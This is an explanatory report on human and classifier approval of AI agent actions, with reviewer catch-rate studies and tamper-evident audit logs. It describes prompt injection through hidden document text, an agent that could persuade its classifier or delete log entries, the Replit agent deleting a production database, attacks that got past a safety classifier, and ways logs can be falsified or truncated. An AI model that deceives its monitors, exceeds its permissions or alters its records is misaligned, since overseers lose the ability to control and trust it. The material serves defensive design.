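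Batch approval suits routine work, such as 40 receipt messages that differ only in name and date. The screen should group the messages by what varies, so that one with an attachment or an unusual address stands out. Each message needs its own approval hash, so that changing one doesn't void approval of the other 39. Developers should check how a framework groups actions. In the OpenAI SDK, one approval of the computer-use tool can cover a sequence of actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking.

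The SDK also offers "always approve", which approves every later call to a tool for the rest of the run. For a mail tool, that would include messages to any address. Wang, Li and Tian warn that such permissions keep growing because nothing reduces them. They cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025 after an overly broad configuration had given it write access during a development task. AWS recommends letting people revoke any standing approval, and either requiring regular confirmation of riskier ones or not offering them.

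### The approval record

The approval record extends the tool-call record with the facts about the human decision. For the adjuster's message, it contains these values.

| Field | Entry for e-247 |
|---|---|
| Approval identifier | a-58 |
| Approval hash | 6ac2 |
| Attachment hash | 3e90 |
| Hash of the screen as shown | f08d |
| Rule and version | More than ten people, 28 September |
| Requested by | Employee 0417, through claims-agent 2.4 |
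| Approver and role | Employee 0233, claims manager |
| Authentication | Approval application, hardware key |
| Notified, opened, decided | 13:02, 13:09, 13:18 |
| Deputies notified | None |
| Decision and reason | Approved: the adjuster needs the claim dates |
| Valid until | 13:33 |
| Final state | Void at 13:30: attachment changed from 3e90 to c07a |
| Message identifier | None, the tool never ran |

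The insurer has to keep the screen itself as well as its hash. Reasons are worth requiring for both approvals and refusals, although people will write "OK" if they have to give them too often.

After the approval becomes void, the manager receives a notice that claims.csv now contains account numbers. The pipeline restores the copy without those numbers. The agent then proposes the message again as e-252, and the manager reviews it under a new approval identifier.

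## How often reviewers catch dangerous actions

The claims manager now sees the exact message, a fixed attachment and the reason for the pause. Whether this protects the 1,200 people in claims.csv depends on how often a reviewer in her position notices a problem. The escalation rule was based on the assumption that she catches 80 per cent of harmful items, but reviewers in a large experiment with programmers' tools caught 13.6 per cent.

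### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve each of these actions. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, in which a language model makes that decision, the default on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

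Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

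The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. It follows that 137 commands were stopped by both.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
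| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row shows how much human review would add to a software check. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught six, about 5 per cent. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 89.6 per cent, hardly more than auto mode alone.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 cases, but these real reviewers missed most dangerous commands even while they were fresh. Fatigue can therefore explain the decline but not the low starting rate. Part of the decline may also be because people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

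The 13.6 per cent figure may not apply to reviewers in general. Anthropic tested its own product and benefits when customers let that product run for longer. The testers were not risking their own code and could reasonably assume that a test environment was harmless. The article does not report how many of the commands were distinct, so the 89 per cent may rest on far fewer than 1,053 different cases. It also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which matters because someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught about the same share of dangerous commands.

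The task also differed from the claims manager's. A destructive command looks wrong to a programmer, but an e-mail with the wrong attachment can look identical to one with the right one. But she reads plain language, knows the supplier and can phone them. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. By itself, this figure is weak evidence of how carefully they read, because most prompts are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

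By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database (the live one a business depends on). In auto mode the share was 2.4 per cent.

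This evidence from real work supports the experiment's result, but less firmly than the two percentages suggest. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in experience or in their tasks, and a model made the judgements. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, ten of them with serious harm, and the monitoring flagged 159 sessions in manual mode and 417 in auto mode, including all the harmful ones. The shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the two modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests that the monitoring worked this way, but the published figures don't rule it out.

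### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier, a model that stands in for the human approver. Most tool calls never reach it. Read-only tools run without this check, and so do edits to files inside the project folder, which the programmer can inspect later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the computer.

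The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage runs the same model on the same input but has it reason step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
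|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it misses more dangerous actions. The 17 per cent miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95 per cent interval is roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The true rate may be higher, because the 52 cases come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, which excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

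The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because the agent could argue the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes tool results because hostile text enters through them. The classifier did worse in tests with both included. With tool calls alone, it missed even fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

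This design suits the insurer's archive. The hidden sentence in notes.docx could mislead the agent, but it would never reach the classifier. The classifier would compare the employee's request to answer a supplier with the agent's e-mail to an unknown address. However, it can't tell where an address came from. A tool call looks the same whether the agent found the address in the supplier register or copied it from a stranger's document, so the gateway still has to check the register itself.

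In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user's request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Changes to the instructions have not fixed this without doing more harm than good. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

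Both articles advise people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves. This advice concerns careful review, whereas the catch rate of 13.6 per cent comes from an experiment in which people clicked through a long series of prompts. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Neither article reports how many dangerous actions such a person catches.

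On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety data still cover only Claude Code, so an insurer that used one of these apps for claims files would be relying on results from programming tasks.

### Tests by other researchers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got far worse results from auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 server administration requests with a clear goal but an unclear permitted scope, and checked 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

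The requests were deliberately ambiguous, and Ji and colleagues say their figure applies to a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent. They also tested the early 2026 version. Still, office requests are often vague in this way. For example, someone might write "Send the claims to the adjuster" without specifying which claims or columns.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 682 programming tasks, using models from companies other than Anthropic as the agent and the classifier. Harm occurred in 14.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.7 per cent for the same agent without approval. Because of these substitute models, and because the runs without approval used a different harness, the comparison is better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's product.

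Auto mode did better in the tests that Anthropic commissioned, but those tests provide less evidence for it than they seem to. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts per model to hijack three Claude models through prompt injection, and none succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09 per cent succeeded with all permission checks off, so the models resisted nearly every attack on their own and auto mode had little to block. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did find staged attacks that got past the classifier, and Anthropic then made changes that reduced the miss rate on such attacks from 12 to 7 per cent.

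### Fatigue, trust and missing information

Psychologists use two terms for what goes wrong when people supervise machines. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows many warnings, most of them false. In hospitals, for example, doctors override large numbers of drug-interaction alerts. Automation bias means that people tend to accept what an automated system produces and check it less than the evidence warrants. It can affect even the first case of the day, so rest doesn't eliminate it.

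In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a situation close to the insurer's. They gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent the researchers had manipulated. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6 per cent of the participants noticed an attack, and in some scenarios specialists were more easily deceived than other participants. The figure shows how rarely people suspect an agent they are using themselves, but it isn't a catch rate for reviewers, because the participants were trying to finish a task, not to approve or refuse a message.

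Li and colleagues also found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because a system that gives warnings seems to be watching for threats. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and the user could easily check the problem.

The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but they often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed the defects as on tasks where they found them. So an approval record showing that the manager opened the attachment and spent nine minutes on it is weak evidence that she examined the right thing.

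Approval prompts sometimes leave out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

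People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked those actions 59.6 per cent of the time and allowed the necessary ones 94.1 per cent of the time.

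Each prompt in that study described the action in plain language, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas at most one of the roughly 101 cases in the insurer's weekly queue is harmful. Experiments on visual search have long shown that people miss targets more often when targets are rare. Yan's result is therefore probably optimistic as an estimate of how often the insurer's reviewers would catch a harmful case in their daily work.

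### From approving steps to watching the agent

As people get used to an agent, many stop approving its steps one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. After 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

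Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. The higher interruption rate fits that interpretation, but Anthropic acknowledges that it would also rise if experienced users set harder tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

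In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude classified the calls and tended to find human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives sending an e-mail to a customer as an example.

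Anthropic argues from these data that rules should not require a person to approve every action, because that would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The argument is convincing for reversible work but not for outgoing mail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, describes asking for approval only after an irreversible step as notification, not control.

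### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, spot malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

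Under the article, providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

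None of this requires approval of every action, so the Act and Anthropic's advice are compatible. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate. Oversight that stopped only one dangerous action in 20 would be hard to call effective, but the duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun, and no court has had to decide what rate is enough. An agent that only summarises claims files probably falls outside Article 14, but the insurer can still use the article's list to test a review screen, for example by checking whether the manager can stop the agent or only refuse one message.

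### The escalation rule with a weaker reviewer

With the insurer's other assumptions unchanged and the catch rate h at 0.136 instead of 0.8, the two thresholds become

lower = 20 / 6,810 ≈ 0.29 per cent

upper = 180 / 43,390 ≈ 0.41 per cent

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Escalate from | Up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumption | 80% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | 0.07% | 0.87% |
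| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 0.24% | 0.43% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 0.29% | 0.41% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | Never | Never |

The row for Yan's participants uses their own rate of wrong refusals, 5.9 per cent instead of 5.

At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the upper threshold is only 1.4 times the lower one. Nobody can estimate a file's chance of harm that precisely, so in practice the insurer would either allow a file or refuse it. An encrypted file with a 0.6 per cent chance of harm, which the insurer previously escalated at an average cost of €80, would now cost €279 to escalate and €199 to refuse. A review saves at most about €7 per file, when the chance of harm is around 0.4 per cent, compared with €139 for the reviewer who catches 80 per cent. Once the catch rate falls to about 10 per cent, review is never worth its cost.

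This calculation applies a result about coding commands to files, and it combines two kinds of review. The assumed €10 per review pays for ten minutes of the manager's time, enough for a phone call, while a tester may have spent a few seconds on each prompt. Ten seconds of the manager's time cost about 17 cents, which gives a range of 0.15 to 0.44 per cent, still a narrow one. A manager who phones the supplier about photos.zip gets information the testers never had, so a catch rate of 80 per cent may be realistic for her. If she only glances at the screen and clicks, 13.6 per cent is the safer guess.

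### Fewer prompts and shorter queues

Asking for approval less often might help, since catches fell from 17 to 5 per cent over a session, but even the freshest testers caught only 17 per cent. In Yan's study, one group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting something. Their prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action.

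Most of the harm came from actions that the rules group approved at the remaining prompts. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the overreach actions that came up, compared with 40 per cent among people who saw every action. Fewer prompts may not have caused the higher approval rate, because the designs differed in several ways and all later recruits joined the rules group. Still, the study provides no evidence that people review actions more carefully when they are prompted less often.

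A better reason to reduce prompts is that some users switch approval off altogether to escape hundreds of requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also points out that practitioners who approve the same thing repeatedly may do so from habit or delivery pressure. If software blocks the dangerous actions it can recognise and lets reversible steps run, the insurer's agent might need approval for only one call in eight, the outgoing message. People would then stay willing to be asked, though they might not review the request more carefully.

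A limit on each reviewer's workload has similar support. Anthropic reports the low figure at fifty prompts, but that isn't a known safe maximum, and the experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention. The insurer's 101 cases a week are about 20 a day. Splitting each day's cases into two sittings takes almost no extra effort, so it is reasonable even on weak evidence. When the queue exceeds the limit, the remaining cases should wait or expire, because hurried approval would defeat the purpose of review.

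### Plans, visible effects and second readers

Users reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of single actions, which is some evidence for plan-level review. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, and nobody has shown that the rejected plans were the dangerous ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also points out that someone who approves a plan can't catch an error in a later argument. The finished message therefore still needs its own review.

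Showing the approver an action's effects has stronger experimental support, although the approver in the experiment was a model. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changed and gives the approver a short report. They tested it on 102 tasks with a destructive action hidden inside an ordinary tool, and on 102 matching harmless tasks with the same request and command. With the report, the share of harmless tasks that the approver wrongly blocked fell from 61.8 to 1 per cent, and the rate of harm on the dangerous tasks fell from 17.6 to 7.8 per cent.

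An insurer can run the macro in invoice.xlsm the same way. It can't test an e-mail by sending it, but the gateway can compute the effect in advance, for example that "1,200 people's names will reach an address that we have never used." *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that approval prompts state the combined effect of a series of steps, because each step may be acceptable on its own. It is still unclear how much such prompts raise a human reviewer's catch rate.

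Two independent reviewers who each catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions would together catch 25 per cent, which is still poor. A second reviewer helps less than this calculation suggests, because real reviewers' mistakes can overlap. For example, testers caught six of the 116 dangerous actions that auto mode missed. A second reviewer helps most when they know something the first doesn't.

### Planted test items

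An insurer can test its own reviewers the way Anthropic did, by putting invented dangerous cases into the queue. Airport security services do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. The 97 per cent approval rate alone could not have shown how few dangerous cases reviewers would catch.

Planted cases may also improve attention by making harmful cases less rare. Adding five a week to the insurer's 101 real cases would raise the harmful share from about 1 per cent to nearly 6. There is little direct evidence of a lasting benefit. Over 90 per cent of Li and colleagues' participants who recognised the risk said the experience had made them more cautious, but this doesn't show that they would catch the next attack.

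Five cases a week take 50 minutes and cost €50 at the assumed wage. After 20 weeks the insurer has 100 results. If reviewers caught 80 of them, the true rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent, which is precise enough for the escalation rule. The insurer would notice a much worse rate within the first month.

The test cases should vary and resemble real mistakes, such as a known supplier's address with one letter changed or a table with one column too many, so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them. Each case should contain only invented people, and the gateway must refuse to send it even if a reviewer approves it. The gateway should also mark each case as a test in a field that reviewers can't see, so that an investigator doesn't later mistake it for a real attempt to leak data.

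## Making changes to the record detectable

A claims manager who approved a harmful message, or the insurer that employs her, may later wish the record were different. An investigator who opens the audit trail months later needs to know whether anyone has altered it since the gateway wrote it.

### Who might alter the record

An outsider who has broken into the insurer's systems may want to remove traces of the break-in. An administrator can already log in to the log server and may want to hide a mistake. The insurer, as operator, owns the servers and employs the administrators, and it has a motive to alter the records when a regulator or a claimant's lawyer asks for them. The agent could also alter the records if it had write access. It might follow a hidden instruction to delete the entries about notes.docx, or delete old logs because the disk is full.

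The agent is the easiest of these to guard against, because the gateway writes the entries and the agent needs no access to them. The log should be on a separate machine, under an account the agent can't use. The gateway's own account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. The gateway's settings need the same protection as the log, so that the agent can't switch off the recording. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes 84 runs of coding agents with this kind of separation enforced. The agents could connect to the outside only through a program that recorded the traffic, and no other outside connection succeeded in any run.

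Separation works less well against an administrator, whose job requires access to the log server, and not at all against the operator. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop such a party from destroying or altering records it holds. They aim instead to ensure that someone else can detect the tampering.

### A hash chain on three entries

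In an ordinary log each entry stands alone, so changing one leaves no trace in the others. A hash chain links them. The program that writes the log stores a hash beside each entry, which it computes from the entry and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. For the first entry, the previous hash h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and all earlier ones.

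Suppose a chain starts with the agent's three calls on the supplier's archive. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Computed from | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e-201: extract archive 4b1e | Starting value and entry 1 | 8c1d |
| 2 | e-202: read item d319 | 8c1d and entry 2 | 52f0 |
| 3 | e-203: e-mail blocked | 52f0 and entry 3 | b7e4 |

An administrator wants to hide that the agent read notes.docx, so he changes d319 in entry 2 to 77f1, the hash of the harmless spreadsheet values. A program checks the log by recomputing each hash from the entry and the stored hash before it.

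| What he changes | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text of entry 2 | Passes | Fails: gives a917, but the log has 52f0 | Passes |
| The text and hash of entry 2 | Passes | Passes | Fails: gives 1d3c, but the log has b7e4 |
| The text of entry 2 and both later hashes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Altering one entry without changing the rest breaks the chain. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 breaks it in the same way.

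*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a chain built with a keyed hash. The test altered logs of ten entries in five ways, such as changing a field or deleting the middle entry, and the check detected all 500 alterations. The test did not include cutting off the end of the log. The result mostly confirms that the code works, since an attacker without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid hash.

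### One canonical form for each entry

As with the approval hash, each entry needs a fixed notation. JSON, the usual text format for log entries, allows several ways to write the same data:

{"tool":"send_email","attachments":3}

{ "attachments": 3.0, "tool": "send_email" }

Most software would treat two records that differ only in the order of their fields as equal, but their hashes differ. If the insurer moved its log to a database that reorders fields, every check would fail even though nobody had changed the data.

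RFC 8785, an internet specification, defines a canonical form that sorts fields by name, removes optional spaces and prescribes how to write numbers and special characters. Sharif's draft log format requires it. Some differences can remain even in this form. For example, a program can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and RFC 8785 doesn't convert one to the other. The insurer can avoid the whole problem by also keeping the exact bytes used to compute each hash.

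### What a chain alone misses

The last row of the table shows the main weakness. SHA-256 needs no secret, so anyone who can overwrite the log can recompute all the later hashes, and the altered chain passes every check. A computer can recompute the hashes for a million entries within minutes.

Removing entries from the end of the chain is even easier. If the administrator deletes entry 3, which records the blocked e-mail, the first two entries still form a valid chain. An attacker who acts soon after an incident will find the entries he wants to remove at the end. Without further protection, replaying the hash chain won't reveal that they are missing. Ojewale and colleagues therefore claim too much for an unprotected chain when they write that auditors can replay it to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail.

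### Signatures, write-once storage and outside checkpoints

A digital signature stops anybody who lacks the signing key from passing off recomputed hashes as the originals. The gateway signs each hash with a private key, and a checker needs only the matching public key. The administrator of the log server can still compute new hashes but can't sign them if the private key is on another machine. Signatures don't reveal that entries have been deleted from the end of the log, because the signatures on the remaining entries are still valid. The insurer also controls the key, so it could alter entries and sign them again.

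If an attacker takes over the machine that holds the key, the older signatures become doubtful as well. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on sealing agents' records, credits Schneier and Kelsey with the solution, published in 1999. In their scheme, the machine derives a new secret key for each entry by hashing the old one, then erases the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine can forge later entries but not those made before the takeover. *NovaFabric* traces the linking of hashes to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to date documents.

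Write-once storage accepts new data but prevents existing data from being changed or deleted until a set date. An administrator therefore can't cut off the end of the log or overwrite entries by ordinary means. As Crosby and Wallach point out, its security depends on the product working correctly. The operator could also fill a second store with a false log and show the investigator that one.

An outside checkpoint makes changes by the operator detectable. The gateway regularly sends the number of entries and the latest hash to somebody the insurer doesn't control, such as its external auditor. If the auditor holds "3 entries, b7e4", a log shortened to two entries won't match, and neither will a recomputed log that ends in 1d3c. A checkpoint is about 40 bytes and reveals nothing about the content of the entries.

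Entries written since the last checkpoint don't have this protection. With hourly checkpoints, somebody could delete the entry for the e-mail blocked at 09:14 without detection until 10:00. The gateway can narrow this gap by sending an extra checkpoint whenever it blocks or escalates a call.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses a blockchain to store checkpoints but notes that timestamping services and public logs can provide similar properties. A timestamping service signs a hash together with the current time. This shows that a version of the log existed by then, but not that it was the only version. The insurer could have two versions stamped and later produce the more convenient one. An auditor is the better choice for this purpose, because an auditor who receives and keeps every checkpoint in order would notice the conflict.

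| Would a check detect it? | Chain | Chain and signatures | Chain, signatures and outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one entry and nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cutting off the end | No | No | Yes, up to the last checkpoint |
| Recomputing the chain without the signing key | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputing the chain with the signing key | No | No | Yes, up to the last checkpoint |
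| Never writing an entry | No | No | No |

### Merkle trees and short proofs

Suppose a customer's lawyer wants proof that the record of the blocked e-mail was in the log when the auditor received a checkpoint. With a chain, the insurer has to hand over every later entry up to that checkpoint, because each one was used to compute the next hash. That is a lot of data, and much of it concerns other customers.

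A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one value remains, called the root. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four entries, then

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that the third entry belongs to the tree, the insurer supplies that entry with d and H(a ‖ b), and keeps the other three entries private. The lawyer's software hashes the entry to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a ‖ b), and compares the outcome with the root the auditor holds.

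The supplied hashes are an inclusion proof. In a log of four entries the proof needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. At 5,000 files a week, eight calls per file and two entries per call, the insurer's log would reach a million entries in about three months.

Crosby and Wallach built a log of this kind and tested it on 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took 3 KB of data, compared with about 800 MB for a classic chain. Their prototype recorded 1,750 events per second on one processor core, so it could record a week of the insurer's entries in less than a minute.

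They describe a second kind of proof, which shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, unchanged. It exposes an operator who rolls the log back and continues with a different history. But the auditors must compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could maintain a different history for each of them.

The best-known use of Merkle trees is Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. The companies that issue certificates submit them to public logs, where website owners can look for certificates for their sites that they didn't order. *Right to History* (2026), a paper that applies the idea to agents, reports that the system now protects billions of certificates. Many outsiders have a reason to check those logs, but the insurer's log is private, so someone has to be assigned to check it.

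### What agent systems offer

The design Ojewale and colleagues published in January 2026 has three layers. The capture layer collects technical events and the decisions people enter. The store layer links the events in a hash chain. The third layer gives auditors tools to check the chain, filter events by model or deployment, and export a selection. Organisations that won't share their logs can publish a signed reference to an entry with a few non-sensitive fields, so that a business partner can link the entry to its own records.

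Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source Python library as a prototype. It stores one JSON record per line, links the records in a SHA-256 chain, and includes a checker that reports the first entry that doesn't match. The design allows for signatures and outside checkpoints, but the prototype relies on the chain alone. They call the extra work for developers modest but didn't measure delay or storage use. They also didn't report any attempts to tamper with the log or a trial with auditors, and they leave studies of how people use such trails to later research.

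Most agent software has less protection than this prototype. The descriptions of tracing systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed mention neither tamper evidence nor signatures. As described, these systems let whoever runs the agent edit, shorten or reorder the log. Wang and colleagues consider such logs adequate for debugging but not for an audit.

Source code is better evidence than a product's description, which can omit features. Dai and colleagues had a language model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that only allows additions, and one of those logs had a checksum, which the same software computes. A model from a second company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts, but no person checked them.

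Newer research systems go further. *NovaFabric* combines signatures, timestamps and a Merkle tree. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that keeps a hash chain, and an organisation can store the chain's latest hash elsewhere.

### An unaltered log can still be false or incomplete

All these methods can show that nobody has changed a record since it was written, but not that the record was true or complete to begin with.

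Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the record that aider's harness keeps, then made the harness falsify that record. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

Records can also have gaps without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of unmodified runs lacked tool calls that the model had made.

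Reading such records more carefully doesn't reliably reveal changes. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, panels of three people noticed 37 per cent of the changes and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the unaltered records.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no such recorder can provide completeness alone. If the team that runs an agent leaves a forbidden e-mail out of its own log, the signed entries are the same as if nobody had sent it, so no check of those entries can reveal the omission.

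### Sequence numbers and the tools' own logs

Sequence numbers show when an entry is lost between the gateway and the log server. The gateway gives each entry the next whole number before sending it, so if the log contains 4,117 and 4,119 but not 4,118, an entry is missing. Calls that bypass the gateway leave no gap because they never receive a number.

To find such calls, the insurer needs a record kept by another system. Mail servers, databases and payment systems usually keep their own logs, and a program can compare these with the gateway's log every day. The program must look for entries in each log that are missing from the other.

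| Gateway's log | Mail server's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Delivered | The records agree |
| No entry | Delivered | The message bypassed the gateway, or the log lost an entry |
| Sent | No entry | Sending failed, or the gateway's entry is false |
| Sent with attachment 3e90 | Delivered with attachment c07a | The file changed after the gateway checked it |

A difference between two records doesn't always show what happened. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three e-mails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record shows who sent the message. The insurer can rule out the last possibility beforehand by giving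 the agent its own mail account.

The two logs also need different administrators, since otherwise one person could alter both to match. The comparison works only for tools that keep their own logs. Reading a file on the insurer's machine may leave no second record, so it makes sense to start with outgoing mail and uploads, where an omission matters most.

Dai and colleagues tested a two-way comparison for coding agents. A program outside the harness recorded all traffic with the model, every process and every changed file. The comparison used rules fixed beforehand and found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found real gaps left by SWE-agent in 15 of them.

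An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added more exceptions to the rules. An insurer will therefore probably need some time to adjust such a comparison to its own systems. Each run lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not apply to long office tasks.

The company that hosts the model can provide a further check on the operator. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched the researchers' own record byte for byte. The operator can't alter these copies, so they are useful in a dispute for as long as the provider keeps them.

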